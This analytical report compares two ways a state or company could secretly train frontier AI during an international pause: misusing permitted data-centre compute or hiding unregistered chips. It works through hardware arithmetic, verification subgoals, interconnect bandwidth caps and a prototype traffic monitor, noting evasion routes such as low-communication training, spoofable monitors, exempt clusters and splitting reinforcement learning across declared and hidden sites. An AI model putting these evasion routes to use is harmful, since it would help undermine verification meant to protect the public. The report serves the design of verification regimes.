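# Covert AI training during a pause: misusing permitted compute or hiding undeclared chips

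## The two routes and the pause they would break

A pause on frontier AI training is an agreed halt, or a steep cut, in the training of the most capable AI models, with some computing still allowed. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have published designs for one. An agreement would need verification, since a state that restrains its own developers will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. A party that wanted to keep training in secret could use a data centre that the pause leaves running for permitted work, or chips that it never reported to the verifying body. Those designing the inspections need to know which route takes less hardware and which is harder to detect, because the two routes call for different instruments and rights of access.

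### Training, inference and the units of compute

Training produces a model by running large amounts of data through a neural network and, after each batch, adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. The same specialised chips can do both, so chips used to answer customers' questions could quickly be switched to training a new model.

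Training and inference differ in the data traffic between chips. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work on one model, and after every step, for weeks, they have to combine their results and update the model's weights before continuing. In inference, a small group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and answers requests independently of the other copies. An interconnect limit, which caps data flow between groups of chips, would therefore hinder training but still allow inference.

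Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. They often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a real run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is 1,000 H100s for a month or 16 H100s for five years. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s a month.

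This is why frontier training has needed so many chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), notes that frontier development tends to take multiple months and was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. A developer with fewer chips can in principle train for longer, but 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and in an open race rivals would overtake the resulting model long before it was finished. A pause loosens that constraint because declared competitors stop advancing while a covert run continues.

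### What three proposed pauses leave running

The amount and kind of computing that stay lawful during a pause depend on the pause's design. The bluntest proposal is a "soft pause" button that could cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested it in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but he would turn to it only if he became convinced that legal liability for AI harms was too weak a measure.

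In the more elaborate version of Buterin's idea, each industrial-scale AI machine carries a trusted chip and keeps running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign an authorisation every week. The authorisation is valid for every machine or for none. Buterin sees this as a strength because it makes it hard to exempt particular users, such as a country's own military. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he answered a US senator's call to stop building large AI data centres by arguing again for a capability to cut 90–99% of compute when needed.

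The 1–10% that survives such a cut would probably be hardware without the lock rather than licensed data centres, if one missing signature stops every locked machine at once. That hardware includes consumer devices, which Buterin deliberately leaves out, and perhaps machines in small countries, which he does not want to coerce. A violator would find few permitted clusters to misuse, and inspectors would worry mostly about industrial chips outside the scheme. Buterin also mentions a simpler approach, in which authorities register hardware and verify its location. That approach would not have to stop every machine together, so governments could leave chosen clusters on, and those clusters would need watching.

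*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers regard superintelligence built with present methods as an extinction risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above a threshold of, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP, possibly for decades. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, smaller runs would need neither, and inference on existing models could continue. Any concentration of more than 16 H100e, hardware worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would at first have continuous physical access, and their first task would be to establish whether the chips were running existing models or training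 new ones.

This design keeps many chips running in known buildings and lets some very small clusters go unmonitored, so inspectors would have to guard against both misuse and concealment. It also depends on FLOP thresholds, and a fixed threshold protects less each year if better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into algorithms as well. Buterin raises a similar objection to rules based on training cost. He points to DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model whose training cost he puts at $6 million, and expects that what takes a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. Over a long pause, both misuse and concealment would require less computing.

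Plan A is the most recent of the three proposals. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan aims to delay superintelligence to 2040. According to the blogger hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the United States and China, and by extension everyone else, would first publicly declare their compute and temporarily stop all new training runs, probably by checking that data centres do only inference. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, interprets the plan as allowing existing systems to be used for products and safety work. After long negotiations, training would resume under the agreement.

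Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thinks about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. The initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If the 99% estimate is roughly right, Plan A would keep nearly all of the world's AI chips switched on throughout the pause, and its safety would depend on inspectors' ability to tell inference from training.

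According to the same summary, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent projects. That is reassuring for the later phase of the plan, when the transparent projects are training again. It is less reassuring for the pause itself, when they are stopped and any progress by a covert project gains ground on them. Plan A raises a related worry about a complete and permanent halt, which it calls Plan S. In hardlyworking1's account, it holds that no such halt can stop every covert project, and that the risk of a defector secretly developing superintelligence grows the longer the halt lasts.

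### Diversion and undeclared chips

Baker and colleagues offer a framework that separates the two routes. In it, a government or company (the Prover) tries to show that it is complying, and a Verifier checks. The Verifier has four subgoals. Two concern what the Prover has declared. The Verifier checks that models and outputs were produced as claimed (subgoal 1A) and that they have the properties the rules require (1B). The other two concern anything the Prover has left out. The Verifier checks that the Prover has accounted for all use of its known AI data centres (2A), and that nobody is hiding data centres or large decentralised collections of chips that could be used for violations (2B).

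Undeclared chips, which someone should have reported to the verifying body but did not, fall under 2B. Diversion, the use of declared compute for training that the pause forbids, falls mainly under 2A. The match is slightly imprecise because Baker and colleagues apply the word "declared" to uses of compute, whereas a chip register lists hardware. If an operator runs a forbidden training job and reports nothing for those hours, the gap in the account falls under 2A. If the operator reports the same job as inference, the hours add up but the declaration is false, which falls under 1A. Both are diversion, and a Verifier that checked only the totals would miss the false declaration.

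Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale violations, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Many verification methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements, which may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. Checking small-scale use would also mean intruding on minor clusters and even consumer hardware. Their focus on large-scale violations excludes some of the training that Scher and colleagues would prohibit in the MIRI draft. On the assumptions above, 2,000 H100s running for two months deliver about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the size at which the prohibition begins.

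A violator can choose between the routes, and one who wanted to minimise the chance of discovery would attack the subgoal with the lowest detection probability, as Baker and colleagues point out. The whole regime is then only as strong as that subgoal. If inspectors would catch diversion nine times in ten but an undeclared cluster only three times in ten, the regime would catch such a violator three times in ten. Baker and colleagues caution that this reasoning ignores small violations of several subgoals that add up. Suppose checks on declared clusters could miss the equivalent of 600 chips, and the search for hidden clusters could miss another 600. Neither margin alone would be enough for a run that needs 1,000 chips, but the two together would be, so verifiers have to set their tolerances jointly.

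### Four borderline cases

The two routes differ in whether the verifying body has a current and correct report of the chip. Most violations would clearly fit one route. The table covers four that do not, including the use of a front company, which buys or rents compute for a concealed user.

| Case | Route | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Declared cluster rented through a front company | Diversion | The chips are on the register; the user is concealed |
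| Undeclared chips inside a declared building | Undeclared chips | Inspectors know the building but have no report of the chips |
| Registered chips that later go missing | Undeclared chips, once they leave their reported place | The record of their location is no longer true |
| Small clusters that the rules exempt | Neither, unless one party pools them for a forbidden run | A small cluster carries no duty to report; a pooled collection can amount to a large cluster |

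In the rental case, the state and the owner of the data centre may both be honest. The customer deceives the owner, which then passes on a false description of the work in good faith. Inspectors could therefore expose the scheme either by identifying the customer or by working out what the computation is.

Undeclared chips in a declared data centre are harder to classify. Baker and colleagues phrase subgoal 2A in terms of known data centres, and one of their footnotes mentions "unaccounted-for compute in declared data centers", which would group these chips with diversion. For questions about hardware, it is better to group them with hidden chips, since somebody had to obtain them and keep them off the register. The building matters more for detection, because inspectors already have access to it and can compare the racks and power draw with the declared inventory.

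Registered chips that go missing shift from diversion to the hidden-chip route. Misusing them at their registered location would be diversion, but after an unreported move, inspectors can no longer measure how they are used. A stocktake against the register will still reveal that they are missing, even if nobody knows where they went, whereas it would not reveal chips that were never registered.

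The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the point at which a run needs approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which runs are prohibited. Someone could therefore use a single exempt cluster to break the approval rule, but the cluster would be too slow for a prohibited run to be practical.

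Baker and colleagues treat chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. A pause that limited only how many chips could be in one place would need a similar rule to cover pooling across locations. How far such pooling could work in practice depends on low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely and in compressed form.

### Two meanings of "less hardware" and of "harder to detect"

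The hardware each route needs can be measured by the chips a violator must acquire or the chips it must use. Diversion requires no new chips. For the undeclared route, the number of new chips depends on when the concealment began. A party that starts after the declarations are complete must obtain every chip outside the register, for example by smuggling chips out of legal trade. A party that already owned its chips and left some off its declaration acquires none, but it gives up the lawful work those chips could have done.

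Diversion needs no new chips, but it can tie up more of them than a hidden site would. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 29,000 H100-days at 40% of peak speed on either route. If an interconnect limit on declared clusters cut that speed to 20%, the same run would take 58,000 H100-days there, so diversion would need twice as many chips as a hidden site without the limit to finish in the same time. The diverted chips would also be missing from permitted work, which is easier to notice when the permitted pool is small. Diverting 1,000 chips takes 1% of a cluster of 100,000 but half of a cluster of 2,000.

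Detection can likewise mean finding the chips or finding out what they compute. Baker and colleagues observe that knowing where a data centre is falls far short of knowing how its operator uses it. In a diversion case, inspectors know the location from the start and must determine the use. Their evidence comes from measurements and samples with margins of error, and honest operators will produce discrepancies too, so an accusation may rest on a disputed statistical finding. With undeclared chips, the hard part is finding them. Once inspectors find a hidden cluster, they need not show what it computed, because failing to report it is already a breach.

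The two routes also differ in how long inspectors have to discover them. Inspectors can detect forbidden work on a declared cluster only while it runs, or afterwards from any records and model files that remain. They can discover a hidden cluster from the day it is assembled, even if it is not training anything. But inspectors at a declared site can make specific demands. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that verifiers could presume a refusal indicates a substantive breach, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That power is of little use against undeclared chips until inspectors have a particular site to ask about, identified through intelligence, chip records or a whistleblower.

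## Calculating how much hardware each route needs

A forbidden training run takes the same number of useful operations wherever it happens, so one formula serves both routes:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds × efficiency of the route)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a well-run training job achieves. The efficiency of the route is 1 for an ordinary cluster with fast connections and below 1 when something specific to the route slows the work, such as an interconnect limit on a declared cluster or the distance between undeclared chips.

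### The chips for one frontier run

The largest known training run as of July 2026 produced Grok 4, a model from the US company xAI, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models. Epoch's list may well be out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited beyond early 2025, and there appears to be no published estimate for those of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so one more year of growth after Grok 4 would mean a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

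*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, at 200,000 chips and 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip. The calculation also assumes 40% utilisation, as before, and a run of 180 days. One H100 then performs about 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP over the run, so a run the size of Grok 4's needs about 80,000 of them.

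| Training run | H100s for a 180-day run | H100s for a two-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft's prohibition begins | 160 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 400 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (one more year of growth) | 400,000 | 100,000 |

A stock of 80,000 H100s is no longer large by industry standards. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data centre had that capacity in August 2024, and by June 2025 the largest had 300,000 H100e. Scaling down Pilz and colleagues' figures for Colossus ($7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts) suggests that 80,000 H100s would cost about $2.8 billion and need about 120 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates Nvidia's newer GB200 at about 2.5 H100e, so about 32,000 of those would do the same work.

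Verifiers should not treat 80,000 chips as a minimum. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, about twice its 16-bit speed, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at major AI labs. If the whole run could use 8-bit formats at the same utilisation, it would need about 40,000 chips.

The length of the run matters at least as much. Epoch AI estimates that longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Because a pause would halt its rivals, a violator could train for even longer. One that could wait two years for a run to finish would need only a quarter of the chips, and two of the proposed pauses would last much longer than that.

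The formula can understate the hardware a covert project needs, because it covers only the final training run and not the experiments that precede it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier finding that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, a pattern Epoch also sees at other labs. If the final run accounted for a quarter of a covert project's computing, the project would need four times as much in total, which is 320,000 chips for 180 days or 80,000 for about two years. A party that had finished its experiments before the pause began would avoid most of the extra computing. The total matters most in a long pause, when a violator would have to develop new methods in secret.

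### The world's stock of AI chips

How easy it is to get 80,000 chips depends on how many exist. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports a Stanford University figure of 17.1 million for early 2026.

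These totals are uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about a million H100e from its ownership data after finding that it had failed to subtract the chips of Oracle, a large owner, from a residual category, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Epoch AI also calculates H100e from each chip's specified peak 8-bit speed, whereas the run above used 16-bit speed. This mismatch matters little because peak speed usually scales inversely with the number of bits, so a chip worth two H100s in one format is worth about two in the other.

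Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. A Russian news report on that work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Makers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, so that growth implies roughly 31 million by mid-2026.

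The calculations below put the world's stock at 20 million, the figure for the end of 2025, because the best estimate of smuggled chips refers to the same date. A run of Grok 4's size would use 0.4% of that stock for half a year, or about 0.26% of the mid-2026 stock. The stock grows each year without a pause, so a run of any fixed size takes a smaller share of it.

### Comparing the permitted pool with the hidden pool

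Let S be the world's stock of AI chips and r the share of it that stays in permitted use during the pause. If violators divert a fraction d of that permitted compute, they have d × r × S chips for forbidden training. Let u be the share of S that is undeclared, so that the hidden pool holds u × S chips. At equal efficiency, the two routes supply the same number of chips when

d = u / r

The size of the world's chip stock affects whether a run is possible at all, but it cancels out when comparing how many chips each route supplies. Each cell in the table shows the share of permitted compute that violators would have to divert to match the whole hidden pool.

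| Permitted share r | Hidden share u = 0.1% (20,000 chips) | Hidden share u = 3% (600,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (200,000 chips) | 10% | 300%, which is impossible |
| 10% (2 million chips) | 1% | 30% |
| 50% (10 million chips) | 0.2% | 6% |

The 1% and 10% rows correspond to Buterin's proposed cut of 90–99%, assuming the remaining compute sits in licensed clusters. The 50% row is an assumed value for a pause that leaves much of today's inference running. Plan A would leave nearly all chips on, so r would approach 100% and d would nearly equal u.

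For the hidden share, 0.1% is of the order that estimates of how large a cluster could stay unnoticed would suggest, while 3% comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China through smuggling by the end of 2025. (The "diversion" of its title is the removal of chips from legal trade, a different thing from the misuse of declared clusters.)

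The two values of u lead to opposite conclusions at the top of the table, where r is 1%. If u is 3%, the hidden pool is three times the size of the entire permitted pool, so no amount of diversion could match it. If u is 0.1%, violators could match the hidden pool by diverting a tenth of the permitted compute. When r is 50%, diverting a few per cent is enough for either value of u.

Smuggled chips are an imperfect stand-in for undeclared ones, because their owners could still report them once a pause began. If China declared every chip on its territory, including smuggled ones, earlier smuggling would add nothing to u. Legally obtained chips could also be missing from a register. Pilz and colleagues collected public records on AI supercomputers around the world and estimate that their dataset captures only 10–20% of total capacity. An inspectorate relying only on such records would start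 with most of the world's AI chips missing from its register. The hidden share therefore depends heavily on how good the first declarations are, and the 3% figure is more a warning of how much can escape an existing control than a forecast of that share.

The hidden share, u, can also fall while the number of hidden chips stays the same. If the stock grew to 31 million H100e while the number of smuggled chips stayed at 660,000, u would drop from about 3% to about 2%, but the hidden pool could still support eight runs the size of Grok 4's at once. A regime that registered new chips at the factory would lower u every year without finding any of the chips already hidden.

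### What the 80,000-chip run takes from each pool

The run would occupy 40% of all permitted compute for half a year at r = 1%, 4% at r = 10%, and 0.8% at r = 50%. If the violator used undeclared chips instead, the run would occupy 13% of a 3% pool for the same half year. A 0.1% pool, which is 20,000 H100s, has only a quarter of the chips needed to finish in that time, so the run would take about two years.

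No violator can draw on all of the world's permitted compute or all of its undeclared chips, as these percentages assume. For diversion, the holdings of individual labs give a more realistic picture. Epoch AI's median estimates for five labs at the end of 2025 run from 1.74 million H100e at OpenAI, the largest holder, down to 615,000 at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI lab in between. If a pause let each lab keep a tenth, OpenAI would have about 174,000 H100e. A covert run of 80,000 H100e, which is 4% of the world's permitted compute, would take up 46% of OpenAI's share and about 80% of Meta's, and SpaceXAI would not have enough.

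If the permitted share were half, the run would take 9% of OpenAI's compute or 26% of SpaceXAI's, which might be easier to hide among ordinary fluctuations in demand. A government that could direct several operators at once would need a smaller percentage of each one's compute, but would have to involve more people.

Concentration has the opposite effect for undeclared chips. Smuggled chips are 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's total compute, according to Epoch AI. China would then have about 2 million H100e, including about 1.3 million from legal imports and domestic production. If China declared only those 1.3 million and kept a tenth of them running, its permitted pool would be about 130,000 H100e, a fifth the size of the 660,000 H100e it had smuggled. China would have to keep about half of its declared chips running for the two pools to be equal. In the worldwide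 table, with u at 3% and r at 10%, diverting 30% of permitted compute would match the hidden pool, but in China even diverting all of it would fall far short.

This example assumes that the government could gather smuggled chips from the many firms that bought them, and that none of the firms would report theirs. Epoch's 90% interval for the number of smuggled chips is also wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite these uncertainties, verifiers who judge the hidden route by its share of world compute will underrate it if the undeclared chips are concentrated in a few countries. They will also overrate diversion if they forget that permitted compute has many separate owners.

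### Slowdowns on monitored clusters and among scattered chips

So far both routes have had the same efficiency. If an interconnect limit slows training on declared clusters by a factor a, diversion needs a times as many chips. If scattering undeclared chips across many sites raises the requirement by a factor b, the hidden route needs b times as many. The break-even point becomes

d = (u / r) × (a / b)

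Engineering work on interconnect limits suggests values of a from about ten to about a thousand. For b, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) used a simulation to estimate that scattering a run of 10²⁵ FLOP across many sites roughly triples the hardware needed. A run of Grok 4's size is fifty times larger, so the factor of three is only an illustration here. A violator with one large hidden site would not need the extra hardware.

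| Route and condition | H100e for a 180-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Demand on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion, no limit | 80,000 | 40% at r = 1%; 4% at r = 10%; 0.8% at r = 50% |
| Diversion, tenfold slowdown | 800,000 | Four times the pool at r = 1%; 40% at r = 10%; 8% at r = 50% |
| Diversion, thousandfold slowdown | 80 million | Eight times the pool even at r = 50% |
| One hidden site | 80,000 | Four times the pool at u = 0.1%; 13% at u = 3% |
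| Scattered hidden chips, threefold penalty | 240,000 | Twelve times the pool at u = 0.1%; 40% at u = 3% |

A thousandfold slowdown would rule out diversion for a run of this size, since the run would need four times as many chips as existed at the end of 2025. A tenfold slowdown would make diversion impossible within 180 days at r = 1%, but at r = 50% the run would need only 8% of the permitted pool. The tenfold slowdown would constrain a single operator much more. If OpenAI kept half of its end-2025 compute, it would have to divert over 90% of that half, and none of the other four labs would have enough.

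Smaller runs are harder to prevent. The smallest run that the MIRI draft prohibits, at 10²⁴ FLOP, needs 160 H100s for 180 days without an interconnect limit, 1,600 with a tenfold slowdown and 160,000 with a thousandfold one. At r = 50%, 160,000 chips are 1.6% of the permitted pool. An interconnect limit that prevents the training of a new frontier model could therefore still allow runs that exceed a low FLOP threshold. Hidden chips would also be enough for a run of this size, since 160 chips are less than 1% of even the 20,000-chip pool.

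The calculation also assumes that the limit applies to every declared cluster. Some permitted work, such as large scientific simulations, may need fast connections between many chips. If 5% of a permitted pool of 10 million H100e were exempt for this reason, the exempt clusters would hold 500,000 H100e running at full speed, and an 80,000-chip run would take up 16% of them. A violator would use the exempt clusters however strong the limit was elsewhere, so verifiers should do this calculation separately for each class of declared cluster.

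### Which assumptions change the answer

Which route needs the fewest chips depends only on a and b. Without an interconnect limit, diversion needs as many chips as one hidden site and a third as many as scattered hidden chips. With any effective limit, diversion needs more chips than a single hidden site, but it needs more than scattered chips only if the limit slows training more than threefold. A tenfold slowdown exceeds that threshold, though a better method of training under the limit could reduce the slowdown enough to reverse the order.

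Which route can supply more computing also depends on the shares r and u. If the permitted share r is 10% and the hidden share u is 0.1%, diverting 1% of the permitted chips matches the hidden pool, and diversion looks like the larger threat. Raising u to 3% lifts the break-even point to 30%. Adding a tenfold slowdown for diverted chips lifts it to 300%, so even complete diversion would supply less computing than the hidden chips, provided that those were together in one place. If the hidden chips were scattered, at a threefold penalty, the break-even point would be 100%, meaning that complete diversion would supply the same amount of computing as the hidden chips.

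The slowdown (a) has the widest range of the four inputs. The values considered here, from no slowdown to a thousandfold one, move the break-even point by a factor of 1,000. The permitted share (r) moves it by a factor of 50, the hidden share (u) by 30 and the scattering penalty (b) by three. The designer of a pause largely controls the slowdown and the permitted share, and can influence the hidden share by registering chips early and thoroughly. The violator mostly controls the scattering penalty.

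Time and the size of the run do not affect the break-even point, but they determine whether a small pool is dangerous. The 20,000 undeclared chips at u = 0.1% cannot complete a run of Grok 4's size in 180 days, but they can in two years, and they can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five months. Better algorithms would have the same effect as more time. If researchers found a way to reach Grok 4's capabilities with a tenth of the FLOP, 8,000 chips would be enough for a 180-day run, and a hidden share that seemed tolerable when the pause began would no longer be tolerable.

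The same arithmetic shows how small a diversion auditors of declared clusters have to detect. To stop a 180-day run of Grok 4's size, they have to detect diversion of 0.4%/r of the permitted compute, multiplied by the slowdown from any interconnect limit. Without a limit, that is 4% at r = 10% and 0.8% at r = 50%. A tenfold slowdown raises these thresholds to 40% and 8%, so the audit can be much coarser. A longer pause lowers them. Over two years, even with the tenfold slowdown, auditors would have to detect a steady diversion of 10% of the permitted compute at r = 10%, or 2% at r = 50%.

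## Tests of physical limits that allow inference and hinder training

The slowdown from an interconnect limit was the least certain input in the calculation above, with values from about ten to about a thousand. The evidence for it is arithmetic about data traffic, a four-chip prototype, and an extrapolation from one unusual training run. Researchers have also tested regularly erasing the memory of chips in declared clusters and monitoring the clusters' power draw and similar signals. Monitoring does not slow training but may reveal it.

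### Why training moves more data than inference

During inference, groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model work independently, but during training they have to combine their gradients after every step. A gradient contains one number for every weight, showing how that weight should change, so its size grows with the model's.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more network traffic training needs than inference, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradient takes up 1.34 TB, and each group of chips has to send and receive that much in every training step. If a step lasts 10 seconds, that is about 270 GB a second. A group of 72 chips that uses the same model to answer questions might process 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per chip per second. At two bytes per token, that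 is 1.4 MB a second, nearly 200,000 times less.

An interconnect limit exploits this gap. Data centres usually connect their racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, through two networks. A fast internal network carries gradients, and a general one carries prompts, replies and model files. An operator could remove the internal network with little harm to inference if each copy of a model fits inside one rack. This alone would probably not slow training much, because a modern data centre's general network may be able to carry a gradient in seconds. Verifiers would therefore have to cap the general network's bandwidth as well.

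Suppose they set the cap at 10 MB/s per rack, several times what a rack serving text needs. For a model with one trillion weights, an update at one byte per weight is 10¹² bytes:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds ≈ 28 hours

A training step that used to take 10 seconds would now take 28 hours. The analysis *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a strong model needs at least thousands of successive steps. Even a thousand would take more than three years, so conventional training of such a model would in practice stop.

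Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out much of the theoretical case for such limits. They give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and an outside connection fast enough for text but not for gradients. They thought the approach would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see the operator's code.

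### The interconnect-limit prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built their prototype in a research training programme, supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the servers. A monitoring program on each server recorded the traffic, and the system raised an alert when the rate exceeded 1 MB/s or the total exceeded 2 GB in an hour.

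They ran three kinds of permitted inference, two conventional training jobs, and one low-communication training job meant to imitate a violator.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Text generation (Llama 2, 70 billion weights) | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation (Stable Diffusion XL) | Bursts of up to about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation (Wan2.2) | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
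| Conventional training (Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, and a small Mixtral model) | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training (Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights) | Occasional spikes of 150–200 MB/s |

The alert caught all the training, including the low-communication job, whose spikes were far above any from inference. The images and videos also stayed under the limit, though they had been a particular worry because their files are much larger than text.

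However, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured only traffic and never ran a training job under a hard cap to see how much it would slow down. They expect that reasonable limits would slow training prohibitively, and give 100-fold as an example. Their figures allow a rough check. The conventional run moved more than 10 TB at about 2 GB/s, so it lasted about an hour and a half. At 1 MB/s the same data would take nearly four months, a slowdown of about 2,000-fold. The low-communication run moved only about 100 GB, which would take 28 hours at 1 MB/s. If it did the same amount of training, its slowdown would be about 20-fold. On this evidence, the cap would still seriously hinder low-communication training but would not come close to stopping it.

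Sarbakysh and Moskvin are fairly confident of their general conclusion but acknowledge the prototype's weaknesses. They call its software trivially spoofable because it ran on the operator's own machines, and they did little to test its security. A working version would need equipment that the verifier can trust. They point to parallel work by Amodo Design, an engineering company, which has prototyped bandwidth limits using separate network processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor also sampled traffic only every 15 seconds and did not cover every possible channel. A hard cap would remove the sampling problem but would still leave some channels uncovered.

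The test also left out much of what large data centres do. Commercial inference often spreads one model over dozens of chips in several servers, which creates traffic that a two-server test cannot reproduce. Developers also use many chips for experiments that may resemble neither ordinary training nor ordinary inference. Some legitimate work would also exceed the thresholds. For example, a server that produced images continuously at 700 KB/s would send 2.5 GB an hour and set off the hourly alert.

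Any strict bandwidth cap makes loading a model onto the chips slow. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model in the test takes up 140 GB, which would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a separate process for approved models, in which a server that the verifier trusts checks the files and then sends them on at full speed.

An interconnect limit also doesn't prevent training that fits within one group of chips with fast internal connections. If the 128 chips in Scher and Thiergart's example were H100s, then at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft's prohibition begins, in about seven and a half months without sending any gradients outside the group. A pause with a threshold this low would need smaller groups or some other check on what each group is doing, while a pause aimed only at frontier-sized runs could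 ignore the problem.

### A ranking of quick measures

If governments agreed to a pause at short notice, they would have to fit verification measures to existing data centres. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* ranks five such measures by whether developers and verifiers could implement them securely within a year.

| Measure | Feasible within a year? |
|---|---|
| Removing the fast cables between racks | Yes |
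| Limiting bandwidth | Yes, down to about 100 KB/s |
| Recomputing a sample of outputs | Probably, but perhaps not precisely enough to leave less than 1% of traffic unexplained |
| Wiping memory | Perhaps impractical, since a wipe would have to cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory |
| Proof of work or memory | Probably, though nobody had demonstrated a robust version |

Proof of work or memory means showing that the declared inference uses nearly all of the machines' computing capacity or memory, leaving little for anything else.

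The 100 KB/s figure comes from Google's use of its chips. In late 2025 Google had roughly 3 million H100e and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. With 100 H100e to a rack, that is about 6,000 tokens per rack per second, or around 20 KB/s. A cap at five times that rate would leave some room for busy periods, and a trillion-byte update would take almost four months to pass through it. The cap would suit only text, however, because the image generator in the Azure test produced bursts seven times higher.

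The ranking orders measures by feasibility, and its author least trusts the top two to work on their own. The author doubts that restricting communication would substantially slow today's training and wants at least one stronger measure: proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or recomputation so exact that less than 0.01% of output could carry anything else. Any one of these would probably delay developers by at least a year. No known prototype met any of the three standards when the analysis first appeared, but the author was more hopeful in a later note, especially about recomputation and proof of memory.

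### Reinforcement learning, low-communication training and the tenfold estimate

The author doubts that restricting communication would work, mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Most of the computing in this training is inference, which an interconnect limit is designed to allow. The author argues that declared clusters could run the inference while a much smaller undeclared site did the rest. A single violation would then combine diversion with undeclared chips, and verifiers who judged each route separately would underestimate both. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their mechanism would prevent reinforcement learning.

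Low-communication training is another problem, because the groups of chips exchange compressed updates only rarely. Much less data has to pass through the cap, so the figure of 28 hours per step no longer applies.

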